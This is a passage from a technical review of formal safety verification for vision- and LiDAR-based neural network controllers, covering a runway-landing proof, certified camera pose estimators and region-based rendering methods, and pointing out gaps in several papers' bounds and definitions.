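For the network queries they used PeregriNN, a verifier that *PEREGRiNN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) describes as sound and complete for ReLU networks. It fixes neurons as on or off one at a time, starting near the input, and uses a relaxed optimisation problem to rule out many combinations at once. When the relaxation is too loose to give an answer, it next fixes the neuron whose relaxed value is furthest from what a real ReLU would output. Khedr and colleagues tested it on networks with up to 1,536 ReLUs. The composed landing network has 35,072, yet the average query took 76 seconds. This fits the earlier observation that most of the camera's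 neurons can't switch within a small cell.

The paper concludes that the network is safe and satisfies the specification.

### How much of the landing the result covers

Checking all 4,096 cells one after another, at 76 seconds each, would take about 86 hours. The paper gives timings for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500, which together make up at most 15% of the grid, and doesn't state that the verifier checked the rest. A proof must cover every cell the machine can reach. This gap is the easiest to close because the queries are independent, so sixteen computers could finish them all in under six hours.

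The machine check looked 20 steps ahead, which is 2 seconds or 50 m of flight. The specification requires that the aircraft never enter the unsafe region, and the illustrated landing is fifty times as long as the flight checked. Extending the check would take little computation because there are only 4,096 cells. A program can follow the arrows from the starting cells until it finds no new cells, which determines whether the aircraft can enter the unsafe region on a flight of any length.

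The limit on $\mu$ is also very lenient. It allows a deviation of 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second, while the aircraft in the illustrated landing changes its pitch by 22.5 degrees over the first 30 seconds. If all the controller's commands lie within 1.1 radians per second of each other, every cell passes automatically. The paper doesn't report the range of the commands, so it isn't clear how much the queries tested.

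The unsafe region is harder to make sense of, because it contains only one state, 800 m along the axis and 200 m up with a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). It leaves out failures one might expect it to cover, such as landing short of the runway or hitting the ground too hard, so avoiding it is little evidence that the landing is safe.

That state also appears to lie outside the grid. The paper gives the focal length as 400 mm but not the pixel size. If the focal length is 200 pixels, as in the earlier examples, the sensor is 32 mm wide. From the unsafe state, the near end of the runway's left edge would then project 188 rows above the centre of a 16-row image, or 592 rows below it if the pitch has the opposite sign. The grid only includes positions from which that end is inside the frame, so no cell would contain the state the machine is supposed to avoid. The software may define the region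 differently.

With the same focal length, an aircraft on the centreline loses sight of the near end of the edge when it is 500 m short of the runway. The last 20 seconds of the approach and the touchdown are therefore outside the grid too. A sound machine needs an extra state for "outside the grid", which the paper doesn't describe. That state must count as unsafe unless a separate argument shows it is safe.

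Many cells in the grid contain no real state, because the runway's length ties $\zeta_3$ closely to $\zeta_1$. For an aircraft on the centreline pitched by no more than 45 degrees, at most 256 of the 4,096 cells contain real states, and skipping the others would cut the 86 hours to about five and a half. A cell that contains real states can still have an impossible centre. For example, the centre (4.5, 12.5, 7.5) puts the two ends of the edge at depths of 1,143 m and 8,000 m, though the runway is only 3,000 m long. The machine can't fly an aircraft from there, so it would need a different starting point within the cell.

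### Bounds in metres applied to pixels

The most serious problem is in $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Santa Cruz and Shoukry derive them from the equations of motion above, whose states are in metres and radians. In those units $\beta$ holds for a single step, because the distance between two aircraft under the same command can grow by a factor of at most 2.85, and $\beta$ allows 3.13. But the paper applies the same functions to the grid, which is in image coordinates.

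If two aircraft in the same state receive commands that differ by 1.1 radians per second, their pitch differs by 0.11 radians after one step. By the $f\tan\alpha$ rule, this moves the runway by about 22 pixels in the image, more than the height of the frame. The paper's $\gamma$ allows a difference of at most 2.6 pixels, or at most 8 with $\beta$ added. The machine therefore lacks arrows for some moves that real aircraft can make, so it can pass a check that the aircraft would fail.

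The same bounds are much too loose for sideways motion in the image. In one step the aircraft flies 2.5 m, which moves the near end of the edge by about 0.04 pixels at a depth of 500 m. But for a cell one pixel wide, $\beta$ alone is 2.7 pixels. In 20 steps the machine can move across the whole frame, while the image from a steadily flying aircraft hardly changes.

Neither fault affects the general method. One remedy is to derive new functions for the motion in image coordinates that include the division by depth. It would probably be simpler to define the grid over distance, height and pitch, where the existing bounds hold, and work out which image coordinates each cell can produce. The verifier needs that information anyway, because the grid fixes only three of the composed network's ten inputs, and the paper doesn't give ranges for the other seven.

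### Limits that the authors concede

Santa Cruz and Shoukry list several limits of their work that concern the method more than the experiment. One is that the camera model must be piecewise affine (made of flat pieces), because a ReLU network can only approximate other functions.

The model also has no image noise. Each state produces exactly one image, so the proof doesn't cover a real system with even a single speck on the lens. Santa Cruz and colleagues (2026) allowed a limited amount of pixel noise, but for a network that estimates the camera's position, and they did not check a closed loop. Other researchers have pursued closed-loop proofs with trained image models that allow images taken from the same state to vary. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies such a model to emergency braking, which it describes as a benchmark that remains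 open.

The last limit is the number of pixels, which affects the grid even more than the camera network. With cells one pixel wide, a 200 × 200 image would need 8 million cells. The camera network would be 156 times as large, but even if each query still took 76 seconds, checking the cells one after another would take 19 years.

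## Camera position estimates with guaranteed error bounds

In the landing proof, every query had to pass through a camera network 136 times the size of the controller. A simpler proof is possible when a system has a separate perception network that estimates the vehicle's pose (its position and orientation). If we can prove that the estimate is never off by more than some amount $e$, the proof about the flight can leave out images and treat the camera and perception network as a sensor with an error of up to $e$.

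The car from the previous section, which steers halfway back to the centre line at each step, shows how the error enters the loop. It now acts on an estimate $\hat p$ of its position $p$ that may be wrong by up to $e$. Its next position is $p-\hat p/2$, so if the car is within $b_t$ metres of the centre line at step $t$, then

$$b_{t+1}=\tfrac12\,(b_t+e).$$

With $e=0.4$ m and a start anywhere on the road ($b_0=2.5$), the next three bounds are 1.45, 0.93 and 0.66 m, and later bounds approach 0.4 m. The car stays on the road for any error up to 2.5 m, but with a 2.5 m error it might never get closer to the centre.

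This calculation allows the error to take its worst value at every step, which is sound but pessimistic. It also requires the bound $e$ to hold in every state the car can reach. A bound proved for distances of 1 to 2 m doesn't apply at 3 m, so the proof must show that the car stays in the region where the bound applies.

### Finding the right cell for a runway

Santa Cruz and Shoukry built an estimator of this kind in 2023 for their two-line runway. A hand-built filter works out which small cell of states the aircraft is in, and the system uses a trained network's estimate of the state only if it lies in that cell. Otherwise it returns the centre of the cell. The result is in the right cell either way, so its error can't exceed the size of the cell, even though they don't verify the network.

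The filter uses the runway line network to find every pixel that the runway could light from somewhere in a given cell. These pixels form a mask, and the filter erases everything outside it from the camera image. It then checks whether what remains is a straight line at an angle and position that the cell allows. It does this for every cell and picks the one that matches. (The 2023 formula for the mask multiplies the images together, which would keep only pixels that are lit in all of them. The mask has to keep pixels that are lit in any of them.)

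Computing a mask requires bounds on each pixel's score over a whole cell. Santa Cruz and Shoukry get them from a property called mixed monotonicity. If a function only rises over a range, its lowest and highest values are at the ends, so two evaluations give exact bounds. A function that rises and falls can be made to rise by adding a steep enough straight line. Suppose the slope of $g$ between $a$ and $b$ is never below $-m$, where $m\ge 0$. Then $g(x)+mx$ never falls, and so

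$$g(a)-m(b-a)\;\le\; g(x)\;\le\; g(b)+m(b-a).$$

If a pixel's score is 0.2 at the lower end of a range 0.1 wide and 0.4 at the upper end, and its slope is at least −1, the score stays between 0.1 and 0.5. With several inputs, the method finds an upper bound by calculating the score with each input that mostly raises it at its upper end and each input that mostly reduces it at its lower end, then adding a correction for each input.

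How much of the image a mask can exclude depends on how tight the slope limits are. The paper's appendix allows each sign comparison a slope anywhere from −2 to 2 at every pixel. With these limits, $m$ is never zero, so the upper bound on every score is positive and the mask can't exclude any pixels. Computing limits separately for each cell would solve this, because far from the runway the comparison and its slope are both exactly zero. The masks in the experiment do remove parts of the scene, so the software presumably uses tighter limits than the appendix.

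The error bound follows from the size of the cells. Each cell is a cube of half-width $r$ in the image coordinates $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_4$. Two states in one cell differ by at most $2r$ in each coordinate, so they are at most $4r$ apart in image coordinates. Converting back to states can increase this distance by a factor of up to $L_h$, the Lipschitz constant of the inverse of $h$ (the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input). The estimate is therefore within $4L_hr$ of the true state. $L_h$ grows without limit as the aircraft comes into line with the left edge of the runway, where $h$ has no inverse, so the region must exclude states near that line.

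The guarantee depends on two assumptions: the rest of the scene does not light any pixel that the runway could light from the aircraft's cell, and it does not look like a second runway.

### The first event-camera test

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the filter on a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. They used a 640 × 480 pixel event-based camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures and so shows mainly edges. A motion-capture system measured the camera's true position. The 27 cells covered heights from 0.8 to 1 m, distances from 1.6 to 1.8 m and pitch angles from 0.5 to 0.7 radians, with no sideways movement.

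They recorded 1,320 images of the runway among other objects. In one image, a standard line detector found several lines unrelated to the runway, while the filter isolated the runway correctly. The paper gives the error of the final estimate for two images, 0.0777 and 0.045, and reports that both are below $4L_hr$. It doesn't give a value for $L_h$, so we can't tell how far below. The range of states is also so small that always guessing the midpoint, without using the camera, would give an error of at most about 0.17.

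Building the masks took about 20 minutes per cell, or 9 hours altogether. A range ten times as wide in each of the three dimensions would need 27,000 cells, and the same computer would take just over a year to prepare them.

### Flat targets made of polygons

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extended the approach from two lines to any flat target that can be assembled from convex polygons, such as a road sign or the painted numbers on a runway. Their camera can also move and turn in all six degrees of freedom. They call the state-to-image map a geometric generative model. It is structured like a neural network, but its parameters come from the target's shape and the camera's optics instead of training.

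The model projects each corner of a polygon with the pinhole equations and then decides, for each pixel, whether the pixel lies inside the projected shape. Suppose one side runs from corner $\lambda_1$ to corner $\lambda_2$. For a pixel $q$, compute the cross product

$$C=(\lambda_{2x}-\lambda_{1x})(q_y-\lambda_{1y})-(\lambda_{2y}-\lambda_{1y})(q_x-\lambda_{1x}).$$

(The expanded version in the paper has the wrong sign on its last term.) The sign of $C$ shows which side of the line $q$ is on. Going round a convex polygon, a pixel inside it is always on the same side, so all the cross products have the same sign. The network tests this by comparing two sums, since

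$$\sum_i |C_i| = \Big|\sum_i C_i\Big|$$

holds only when no two of the $C_i$ have opposite signs.

For example, a triangle has corners (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 8). For the pixel (3, 4), the cross products are 12, 18 and 6. Their absolute values and the numbers themselves both add up to 36, so the pixel is on. For the pixel (7, 7), the cross products are 30, −24 and 30. Their absolute values add up to 84, but the plain sum is still 36, so the pixel is off. For a four-sided shape, this test needs ten ReLUs per pixel plus a threshold, compared with 68 ReLUs for one line in the older construction.

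The test checks one point per pixel, so it can miss a stripe thinner than a pixel that falls between the points. The line network had a similar fault when a whole runway edge fitted inside one pixel.

The model then combines the polygon images pixel by pixel. For black-and-white images $I_1$ and $I_2$, the union is $\min\{1, I_1+I_2\}$ and the intersection is $\max\{0, I_1+I_2-1\}$. A third operation, exclusive or, lights a pixel if exactly one of the two shapes covers it. The border of a stop sign is the exclusive or of a large octagon and a smaller one, and the letter T is the union of two rectangles.

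The model includes the sines, products and division by depth that the runway line network had to omit. It can include them because the method only evaluates the model at many individual poses and never passes it through a ReLU verifier.

### From a grid of tests to an error bound

The generative model acts as a decoder that turns poses into images. Santa Cruz and colleagues use it to train an encoder, a convolutional network that turns images back into poses. They then test the encoder on a regular grid of poses and extend the result to the poses in between.

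Let $\eta$ be the grid size and $\varepsilon$ the largest error the encoder makes at any grid pose. Let $L_D$ and $L_E$ be the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and the encoder. A pose between grid points is within $\eta$ of some grid pose, so its image differs from the one at the grid pose by at most $L_D\eta$, and the encoder's estimate differs by at most $L_EL_D\eta$. Adding the error at the grid pose and the distance between the two poses gives a bound of $\eta(L_DL_E+1)+\varepsilon$. The theorem in the paper also has a term $\delta$ for poses that the camera can't tell apart:

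$$\text{error}\;\le\;(\delta+\eta)(L_DL_E+1)+\varepsilon$$

If noise flips up to $\bar n^2$ pixels, the bound grows by $L_E\bar n$.

For a sign that marks slow vehicles, the grid had a step of 50 mm in position and 5° in rotation, or 1.58 million poses in all. The largest position error on the grid was 375.4 mm. The paper uses $\delta=0$, $L_D=1$ and $L_E=0.1651$, which gives

$$50\times(1\times 0.1651+1)+375.4=433.7\text{ mm}.$$

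Almost all of this is the measured error $\varepsilon$.

The table compares the certified bounds for the sign and for a set of runway markings with the measured errors. The last column gives the worst error of an estimator that ignores the image and always returns the middle of the permitted range. This baseline isn't in the paper.

| Target and quantity | Median error | Largest error on grid | Certified bound | Worst error of a fixed guess |
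|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, position | 57 mm | 375 mm | 434 mm | 816 mm |
| Sign, rotation | 1.7° | 16.0° | 21.8° | 45° |
| Runway, position | 128 mm | 1,963 mm | 2,033 mm | 1,637 mm |
| Runway, rotation | 2.5° | 24.5° | 31.5° | 20° |

For the runway markings, the certified bounds are worse than those of the fixed guess. The encoder's median error is 128 mm, far below these bounds, but a safety proof has to use the worst case. Even the sign's bound is more than seven times its median error.

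All the errors in the experiments were within the certified bounds, but the test poses came from the same grid used to compute $\varepsilon$, so none of them could have had an error above $\varepsilon$. Poses between the grid points would have tested the bounds.

The paper also compares the encoder with five classical methods, which calculate a pose from matched corner points. On the sign, the method with the lowest median position error (3.7 mm) gave no usable answer for 16% of the images. Some of its rotation estimates were also off by as much as 66°, because the sign looks the same after a third of a turn. The encoder's rotation error on the same images never exceeded 11.5°. Its operating region includes only one of the three matching orientations, so the symmetry doesn't make its estimates ambiguous.

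### Jumps in the image

A more basic problem with the bound is that the decoder has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its pixels are either 0 or 1, so two different images are at least 1 apart, even if their poses are very close. With a finite constant $L_D$, any two poses less than $1/L_D$ apart would have to produce the same image. Steps shorter than that can connect any two poses in the range, so every pose would produce the same image.

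The paper's proof assumes that the decoder is Lipschitz continuous, and the calculation uses $L_D=1$. That value is too low even as a rough average. The sign is about 36 cm tall and covers roughly 190 rows of pixels from 1 m away. Moving the camera 1 mm sideways shifts the image by about half a pixel, which flips around 200 pixels along the edges if the sign is a solid shape. The distance between two images is the square root of the number of flipped pixels, so the 1 mm move changes the image by about 14, while $L_D=1$ allows at most 1. A 50 mm move changes it by about 100, while $L_D=1$ allows at most 50.

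The value of $L_DL_E$ can't be right either. This product limits how far the estimate moves when the camera moves. At 0.1651, moving the camera back from 500 mm to 1,500 mm can change the estimate by at most 165 mm. The estimate would then be wrong by at least 417 mm at one end or the other, but the largest error on the grid was 375 mm. So the encoder must respond more strongly than the two constants allow. $L_E$ may refer to outputs rescaled by the network rather than to millimetres, which would explain the discrepancy.

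The 433.7 mm figure is therefore not a proven bound. The approach can be repaired by using a limit $J$ on how much the image can differ between any pose and the nearest grid pose, even if the image doesn't change smoothly. Such a limit always exists because an image has finitely many pixels, and the error is then at most $\varepsilon+\eta+L_EJ$. With $J=100$ and an encoder that shifts its estimate by up to 1 mm per unit of image distance, the bound for the sign would be about 525 mm. Another repair would be to enclose all the images from each small cell and run a neural network verifier on the encoder, which would take more than a million queries for the sign.

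### Poses the camera can't tell apart

Since there are only finitely many images, some poses must produce the same image, and no estimator can tell those poses apart. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore replace the usual requirement of one pose per image with $\delta$-identifiability, which requires that any two poses with the same image are at most $\delta$ apart. This rules out symmetric targets seen from equivalent angles and poses from which the target isn't visible.

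The paper estimates $\delta$ by comparing all the images from the grid. No two of the 1.58 million images of the sign were identical, nor were any two of the 5.83 million images of the runway markings, so it sets $\delta$ to zero. But a grid with a 50 mm step can't detect two poses a few millimetres apart that share an image, and the paper itself explains that such pairs always exist.

This is harmless because the bound doesn't use $\delta$. The derivation above went from the true pose to a grid pose and back without assuming that images are unique. If two distant poses did share an image, the encoder would be badly wrong for at least one of them, and $\varepsilon$ or one of the other terms would have to be large enough to cover that error. However, $\delta$ does limit how accurate any estimator can be. If two poses exactly $\delta$ apart share an image, every estimator is off by at least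 $\delta/2$ at one of them.

### Detecting the target among other objects

The error bound assumes that the image shows the target and nothing else. To check that the target is present, Santa Cruz and colleagues use the encoder to estimate the pose, then generate an image for each point of a fine grid covering all poses within the certified error of that estimate. If one of these images matches the camera's image exactly, the target is present. With noise, the detector accepts a close enough match.

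A match proves that the target can produce the image. The claim that the detector never misses a target depends on grid steps shorter than $1/L_D$, but the constant $L_D$ doesn't exist. Searching the full range would also take on the order of ten trillion images for a single detection, given the sign's certified bounds and steps just under 1 mm and 1°.

For cluttered scenes, the method again divides the poses into cells, masks the camera image for each cell, and runs the detector on what remains. The theorem states that this gives exactly one answer if no clutter falls inside the correct mask. That claim is too strong, because a pose just outside a cell often has the same image as one just inside it, and the method will then accept both cells. A controller would have to be ready for two neighbouring answers. If a limited number of clutter pixels get through, the theorem guarantees a list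 of candidate poses, at least one of which is within the error bound (now including the noise term).

The experiment used the model runway with the same range of positions and the same number of frames and cells as in 2023. The paper shows twelve representative frames in which the clutter is removed and the estimates are within the bounds. Running the encoder on all 27 masked images took 4.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, well within the 40 milliseconds between frames, though this time doesn't include the detector's search.

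### Computing every pose that fits an image

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes a set of poses that is guaranteed to contain the true one, using a single image and the known shape of the target but no trained network. The set includes every pose that could have produced the image, so the method needs no assumption about $\delta$. It also needs no Lipschitz constants.

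The method does most of its computation in advance. It divides the six-dimensional range of poses into boxes and, for each box, encloses the possible image positions of each corner of the target in a polynomial zonotope, a set whose points are polynomials in a few shared parameters. These parameters preserve the connection between the pose and the corner's position, as the $x$ terms do in linear bound propagation. For example, for an angle $x$ between 30° and 90°, the method replaces the sine with $0.4851x+0.2981\pm0.0602$ (with $x$ in radians) and the cosine with a similar line in the same $x$. It then uses the enclosed corners to work out which pixels the target could light from anywhere in the box.

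When an image arrives, the method discards every box that can't account for the lit pixels. It then trims the remaining boxes using one corner of the target at a time. Each corner must lie in some lit pixel, and through the shared parameters this condition limits the pose.

Suppose a camera is 100 m from the target, has a focal length of 250 pixels, and may be up to 4 m to either side. If a corner appears in column $100+2.5x$ for a sideways position $x$, it must fall between columns 90 and 110. If the only lit pixel that could contain the corner covers columns 104.5 to 105.5, then $x$ must be between 1.8 and 2.2 m, which reduces the range from 8 m to 0.4 m. In practice the other five dimensions of the pose vary too, so a single corner narrows the range less, but all the corners constrain the same pose, and the method keeps only the poses that satisfy every limit.

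Ladner and colleagues simulated a landing with 200 × 200 pixel images and three kinds of runway marking, using 100 random poses. They also took 138 real images of the slow-vehicle sign with an event camera at 640 × 480 pixels. The true pose was in the computed set every time. The last column of the table shows how long each side of an average-volume set would be, relative to the full range of poses, if the set were a box with the same proportions as that range.

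| Target | Boxes | Left after filtering | Time per image | Volume of set | Equivalent side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 30 | 5,979 | 42 | 2.8 s | 0.16% | 34% |
| Letter R | 3,966 | 29 | 2.1 s | 0.30% | 38% |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 31 | 2.1 s | 0.64% | 43% |
| Real sign, raw images | 666 | 89 | 3.4 s | 5.54% | 62% |
| Real sign, denoised images | 666 | 49 | 2.1 s | 1.17% | 48% |

The volumes look tiny because there are six dimensions. A set with 0.16% of the volume still spans about a third of the full range in each dimension if it narrows them all equally. The volumes also vary a lot. For the number 30, the standard deviation is more than twice the mean, so a few large sets probably account for much of the average. The sets are larger when the camera is farther away, because many poses then produce nearly the same image.

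Preparing the boxes for the landing took between 10 minutes and just under 2 hours, depending on the marking. Filtering an image took less than a quarter of a second. Trimming took nearly all the remaining time and made the sets 7 to 14 times smaller. An aircraft flying at 60 metres a second covers about 170 metres in the 2.8 seconds the method needs for the number 30. The software is written in MATLAB and doesn't use a graphics card, so it could be faster.

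For the real images, Ladner and colleagues allowed noise in up to 3,072 pixels, or 1% of the image. They also assumed that noise never switches off a pixel along the edge of the target. The guarantee depends on this assumption, because losing one pixel at a corner could make the method discard the true pose.

### Using a set of poses in the loop

A set of possible poses is more useful to a controller than a single estimate with a fixed error. Suppose the car's last position and command imply that it's now between 0.5 and 1.4 m from the centre line, and the new image is consistent with 1.0 to 1.9 m. The car must then be between 1.0 and 1.4 m from the line. Repeating this at each step is called set-based observation. Ladner and colleagues suggest it as a use for their method, and Santa Cruz and colleagues propose something similar for their certified estimates. The controller can then choose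 a command that is safe for every position in the set.

These checks happen during the trip, when the image is known. A proof made before the trip has to cover every image the vehicle might record, so it needs a limit on how large the set can be. Ladner and colleagues report average sizes for 100 random poses, which don't provide such a limit. One could get it by bounding, for each box, how large the set could be after trimming, given any image from that box. None of the three works extends its guarantee to a proof about a moving vehicle.

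## Scenes built from triangles

The camera models so far cover scenes with only a runway or a flat sign. The camera on a drone following a road also captures trees and buildings, and near objects hide far ones. Computer graphics programs store such scenes as coloured triangles, and a verifier can work with the same triangles. The methods in this section divide the vehicle's possible positions into regions according to what its sensor records, so that the sensor's output is easy to describe within each region.

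### Regions for a laser scanner

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) worked this out for LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along a fixed set of laser beams. Their robot moves on a flat floor among straight-sided obstacles, and the scanner always faces the same direction.

Suppose a beam points along the unit vector $e$ and hits a wall on the line $n\cdot z=c$. If the robot is at $p$ and the beam measures a distance $r$, then $n\cdot(p+re)=c$, so

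$$r=\frac{c-n\cdot p}{n\cdot e}.$$

Only $p$ varies, so the reading is an affine function of position (a constant plus fixed multiples of the coordinates). The formula changes only when the beam passes a corner and moves from one wall to another. To find the positions where this happens, the method draws a line backwards from every corner along every beam direction until the line meets an obstacle. These lines divide the floor into regions in which each beam stays on one wall.

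The number of regions rose from 111 with 8 corners and 8 beams to 142,487 with 12 corners and 298 beams, which took 87 seconds to compute. It can't grow faster than the square of the number of lines, because two straight lines cross at most once. The measurements fit this limit, since going from 120 beams to 298 multiplied the regions by six. The paper's description of the growth as exponential is therefore incorrect.

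Inside one region, the scanner and a ReLU controller together form a network with no approximation error. For each pair of regions, a solver searches for a position in one from which the controller would send the robot into the other. The results define a finite-state machine, like the one in the landing proof, and this machine shows the states from which the robot is safe.

The neural network is the bottleneck. To speed up the queries, Sun and colleagues first work out which combinations of active and inactive neurons are possible in a region. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations were possible. For a three-layer network with 62 neurons, this step took three and a half hours for a single region. The paper times the steps separately and reports no safe set for a complete example. Its definition of safety also covers only the time steps, so a robot that passes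 through a thin wall between two steps counts as safe.

### Positions that share an image

Unlike a laser reading, a camera image can stay the same while the camera moves. In the first section's example, the edge of the runway stayed in one column of pixels for more than 800 m of the approach. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) use this property in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. They define an image-invariant region as a set of positions from which the camera records exactly the same image. The controller must give the same command throughout such a region, so running the network once on that image gives the command for the whole region. This requires no analysis of the network's weights, and the network's size and architecture hardly matter.

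The camera in the model can move but not rotate. The renderer projects each triangle with the pinhole equations, discards triangles outside the field of view and clips those that are partly outside. It then moves each projected vertex to the top left corner of the pixel that contains it. A pixel takes a triangle's colour if the pixel's centre lies inside the adjusted triangle. Where triangles overlap, the pixel takes the colour of the nearest one.

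Moving the corners onto the pixel grid keeps the regions simple, because the image then depends only on which pixel each corner lands in. If the corners kept their exact positions, the image would also change whenever a triangle's side crossed the centre of a pixel.

The corner conditions avoid the trouble with division that the runway network had. In the notation of the first section, a corner lands in pixel column $a$ when

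$$a\le u_0+f\,\frac{x'}{z'}<a+1.$$

The depth $z'$ is positive, so we can multiply through by it:

$$(a-u_0)\,z'\le f x'<(a+1-u_0)\,z'.$$

Because the camera doesn't turn, $x'$ and $z'$ are differences between the corner's coordinates and the camera's. Both inequalities are therefore linear in the camera's position, and a region they define is a polyhedron. Clipped triangles add similar conditions for the points where their sides leave the frame.

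### A camera with three pixels

Take a camera with a single row of three pixels, numbered 0 to 2, a focal length of 3 pixels and an image centre at 1.5. A dark wall stands at distance $d$ and runs from 1 m left of the origin to 2 m right of it. Seen from above, the wall is a single edge. If the camera is $x$ metres to the right of the origin, the two ends project to

$$u_{\text{left}}=1.5-\frac{3(1+x)}{d},\qquad u_{\text{right}}=1.5+\frac{3(2-x)}{d}.$$

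At $d=6$, the ends are at $1-x/2$ and $2.5-x/2$. The renderer moves each end to the left side of its pixel and darkens the pixels in between.

| Camera position | Pixel of left end | Pixel of right end | Dark pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1<x\le 0$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $0<x\le 1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| $1<x\le 2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three runs of the network give the command for every position between −1 and 2. If the distance $d$ also varies, the region in the first row becomes $2-d/2<x\le d/6-1$ for distances up to 9 m. Its width is 1 m at $d=6$ m and shrinks to zero at $d=4.5$ m, because the image changes faster when the wall is close.

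### A gap in the definition

Habeeb and colleagues prove that the image can't change while every corner and every clipping point stays in its pixel. This is right for triangles entirely inside the frame. When the camera moves forward, every corner's depth shrinks by the same amount, so the nearest triangle stays nearest.

A clipping point slides along the side of its triangle as the camera moves, so its depth can change while its pixel stays the same. Two surfaces at almost equal depth, such as a road and the foot of a tree, could then swap depth order and change the colour of a pixel within a supposedly invariant region. If the triangle's corners have different colours, the colour at the clipping point also changes. Giving each triangle a single colour and requiring the depth order to stay fixed would prevent both changes.

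### How many regions there are

Each corner of each triangle adds boundaries, and a higher-resolution image adds more. The drone in the experiments has a 49 × 49 pixel camera with focal lengths of 68 pixels horizontally and 92 vertically (its pixels aren't square). If the camera moves 1 cm sideways, a corner 10 m away shifts by 0.07 pixels, so it has about a 7% chance of moving into a new pixel column.

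The table gives rough estimates, made for this comparison, of how many regions a 1 cm square facing the scene contains when all the corners are 10 m away. The paper uses the larger image size for its illustrations.

| Image size | 100 corners | 1,000 corners |
|---|---|---|
| 49 × 49 | 80 | 6,400 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 55,000 | 5.4 million |

Nearer corners and forward movement would increase these numbers.

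### Following the regions to the target

The safety question is whether every flight from a small starting box reaches a target plane without touching a triangle. The basic procedure, CheckSafety, works as follows:

1. Ask a solver for any position in the box. Render the image there and compute its invariant region.
2. Remove that region and ask for another position, until nothing is left.
3. Run the network once for each region and move the region by the resulting command.
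4. Check whether the volume it sweeps through touches a triangle. If so, return "unsafe".
5. Cut off any part that has passed the target plane, and repeat the procedure on the rest.

All the points in a region move by the same amount, so the swept volume contains no impossible positions. Every step also makes some minimum progress towards the target, so the search must end. CheckSafety is therefore sound and complete, apart from the clipping problem.

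The method takes a lot of computation because it splits regions repeatedly. The paper says that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Growth should usually be slower than that, because the regions get smaller and one half as wide crosses about half as many pixel boundaries. For movement along a line, each step adds roughly the same number of cuts. In three dimensions, the number of regions would grow roughly as the cube of the number of steps, which is still a lot when every region needs several solver calls.

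A second version, AbstractCheckSafety, groups the regions that lead to the same command, encloses each group in its convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains it), and moves the whole hull at once. The hull may include positions outside the group, so the procedure may find a collision that no real flight produces. It therefore traces the colliding part back through the earlier groups and reports a collision only if the trace reaches the starting box.

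### The road-following drone

Habeeb and colleagues implemented these procedures in a tool, AirVerif. They tested it on a model of a small quadcopter controlled by a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The network chooses between going straight and moving 30 degrees to the left or right. The scenes show a road with tree-like obstacles and have between 36 and 786 edges. Most flights start in a 1 cm cube and cover about 10 m.

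CheckSafety was limited to 30 minutes for each of 18 cases. It found a collision in all seven unsafe cases, but proved safety in only two of the eleven safe ones. In a safe scene with 66 edges, it had completed 86 paths when time ran out. AbstractCheckSafety, which had no time limit, reached a result in all 18 cases, and its longest safety proof took 40 minutes. But for the scene with 786 edges, the solver couldn't list all the images from the 1 cm cube, and the proof covers a box a quarter of that size.

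### Searching for collisions first

Finding many unsafe flights helps when retraining a network, so the paper also includes a search that looks for collisions first. The search assigns each position a potential, the sum of $1/d_i$ over the distances $d_i$ to nearby obstacles. The gradient of this potential points towards the obstacles. Each region's priority is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the network's command, so a drone heading straight for a single tree scores 1 and one heading directly away scores −1. The search follows the highest-priority regions first.

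Habeeb and colleagues compared this with simulating individual flights from random positions, ordered by the same priority. In seven of nine scenes, 30 minutes of simulation found no collisions, while the region search found between 1 and 12. Collisions in these scenes start from such a small part of the cube that random positions miss them. In the other two scenes collisions were common, and simulation found 23 and 15, against 8 and 3 for the region search. (The printed algorithm goes on following a region after it has hit something, so its totals may include second crashes by the same drone.)

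### Rendering from a whole box of positions

Listing every image becomes infeasible for detailed scenes. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) instead computes a single interval image for the box. Each pixel of an interval image holds a range for each of red, green and blue, and together these ranges cover every image the camera could record from the box.

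The renderer first treats each triangle as if it were alone in the scene. A single triangle has only three corners, so a small box contains few invariant regions for it. In each region, the triangle covers a fixed set of pixels, and the renderer computes the triangle's depth range at each pixel. If the triangle covers a pixel from some positions but not from others, the pixel's colour range includes the colours of both the triangle and the background, and its depth range extends to infinity.

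The renderer then merges the triangles, one pixel at a time. It finds the smallest upper limit on depth among the triangles and discards any triangle whose lower limit is greater, since a nearer triangle must hide it. The pixel's final colour range covers the possible colours of all the remaining triangles.

The three-pixel example shows this if the dark wall has a brightness of 50 and a light wall with a brightness of 200 is behind it, 20 m away and filling the frame. The camera may be anywhere in $-1<x\le 1$, 6 m from the dark wall.

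| Pixel | Depth of dark wall | Depth of light wall | Brightness after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to ∞ | 20 | 50 to 200 |
| 1 | 6 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | ∞ | 20 | 200 |

At pixel 1, the dark wall is certainly in front of the light wall and hides it. At pixel 0, either wall could be visible. If the renderer combined the colours without comparing depths, the colour at pixel 1 would be uncertain too.

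The separate ranges don't capture how the pixel values depend on each other. If we extend the box to $x\le 2$, both pixel 0 and pixel 1 range from 50 to 200. The interval image then includes an image with no dark wall, which the camera can't record from anywhere in the box. A proof would have to cover whatever the controller does when it sees no obstacle.

Colour makes the ranges even looser. In the paper's example, one pixel may be red, green or white. Its red, green and blue ranges then each run from 0 to 255, which allows every colour.

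### Directions, collisions and refinement

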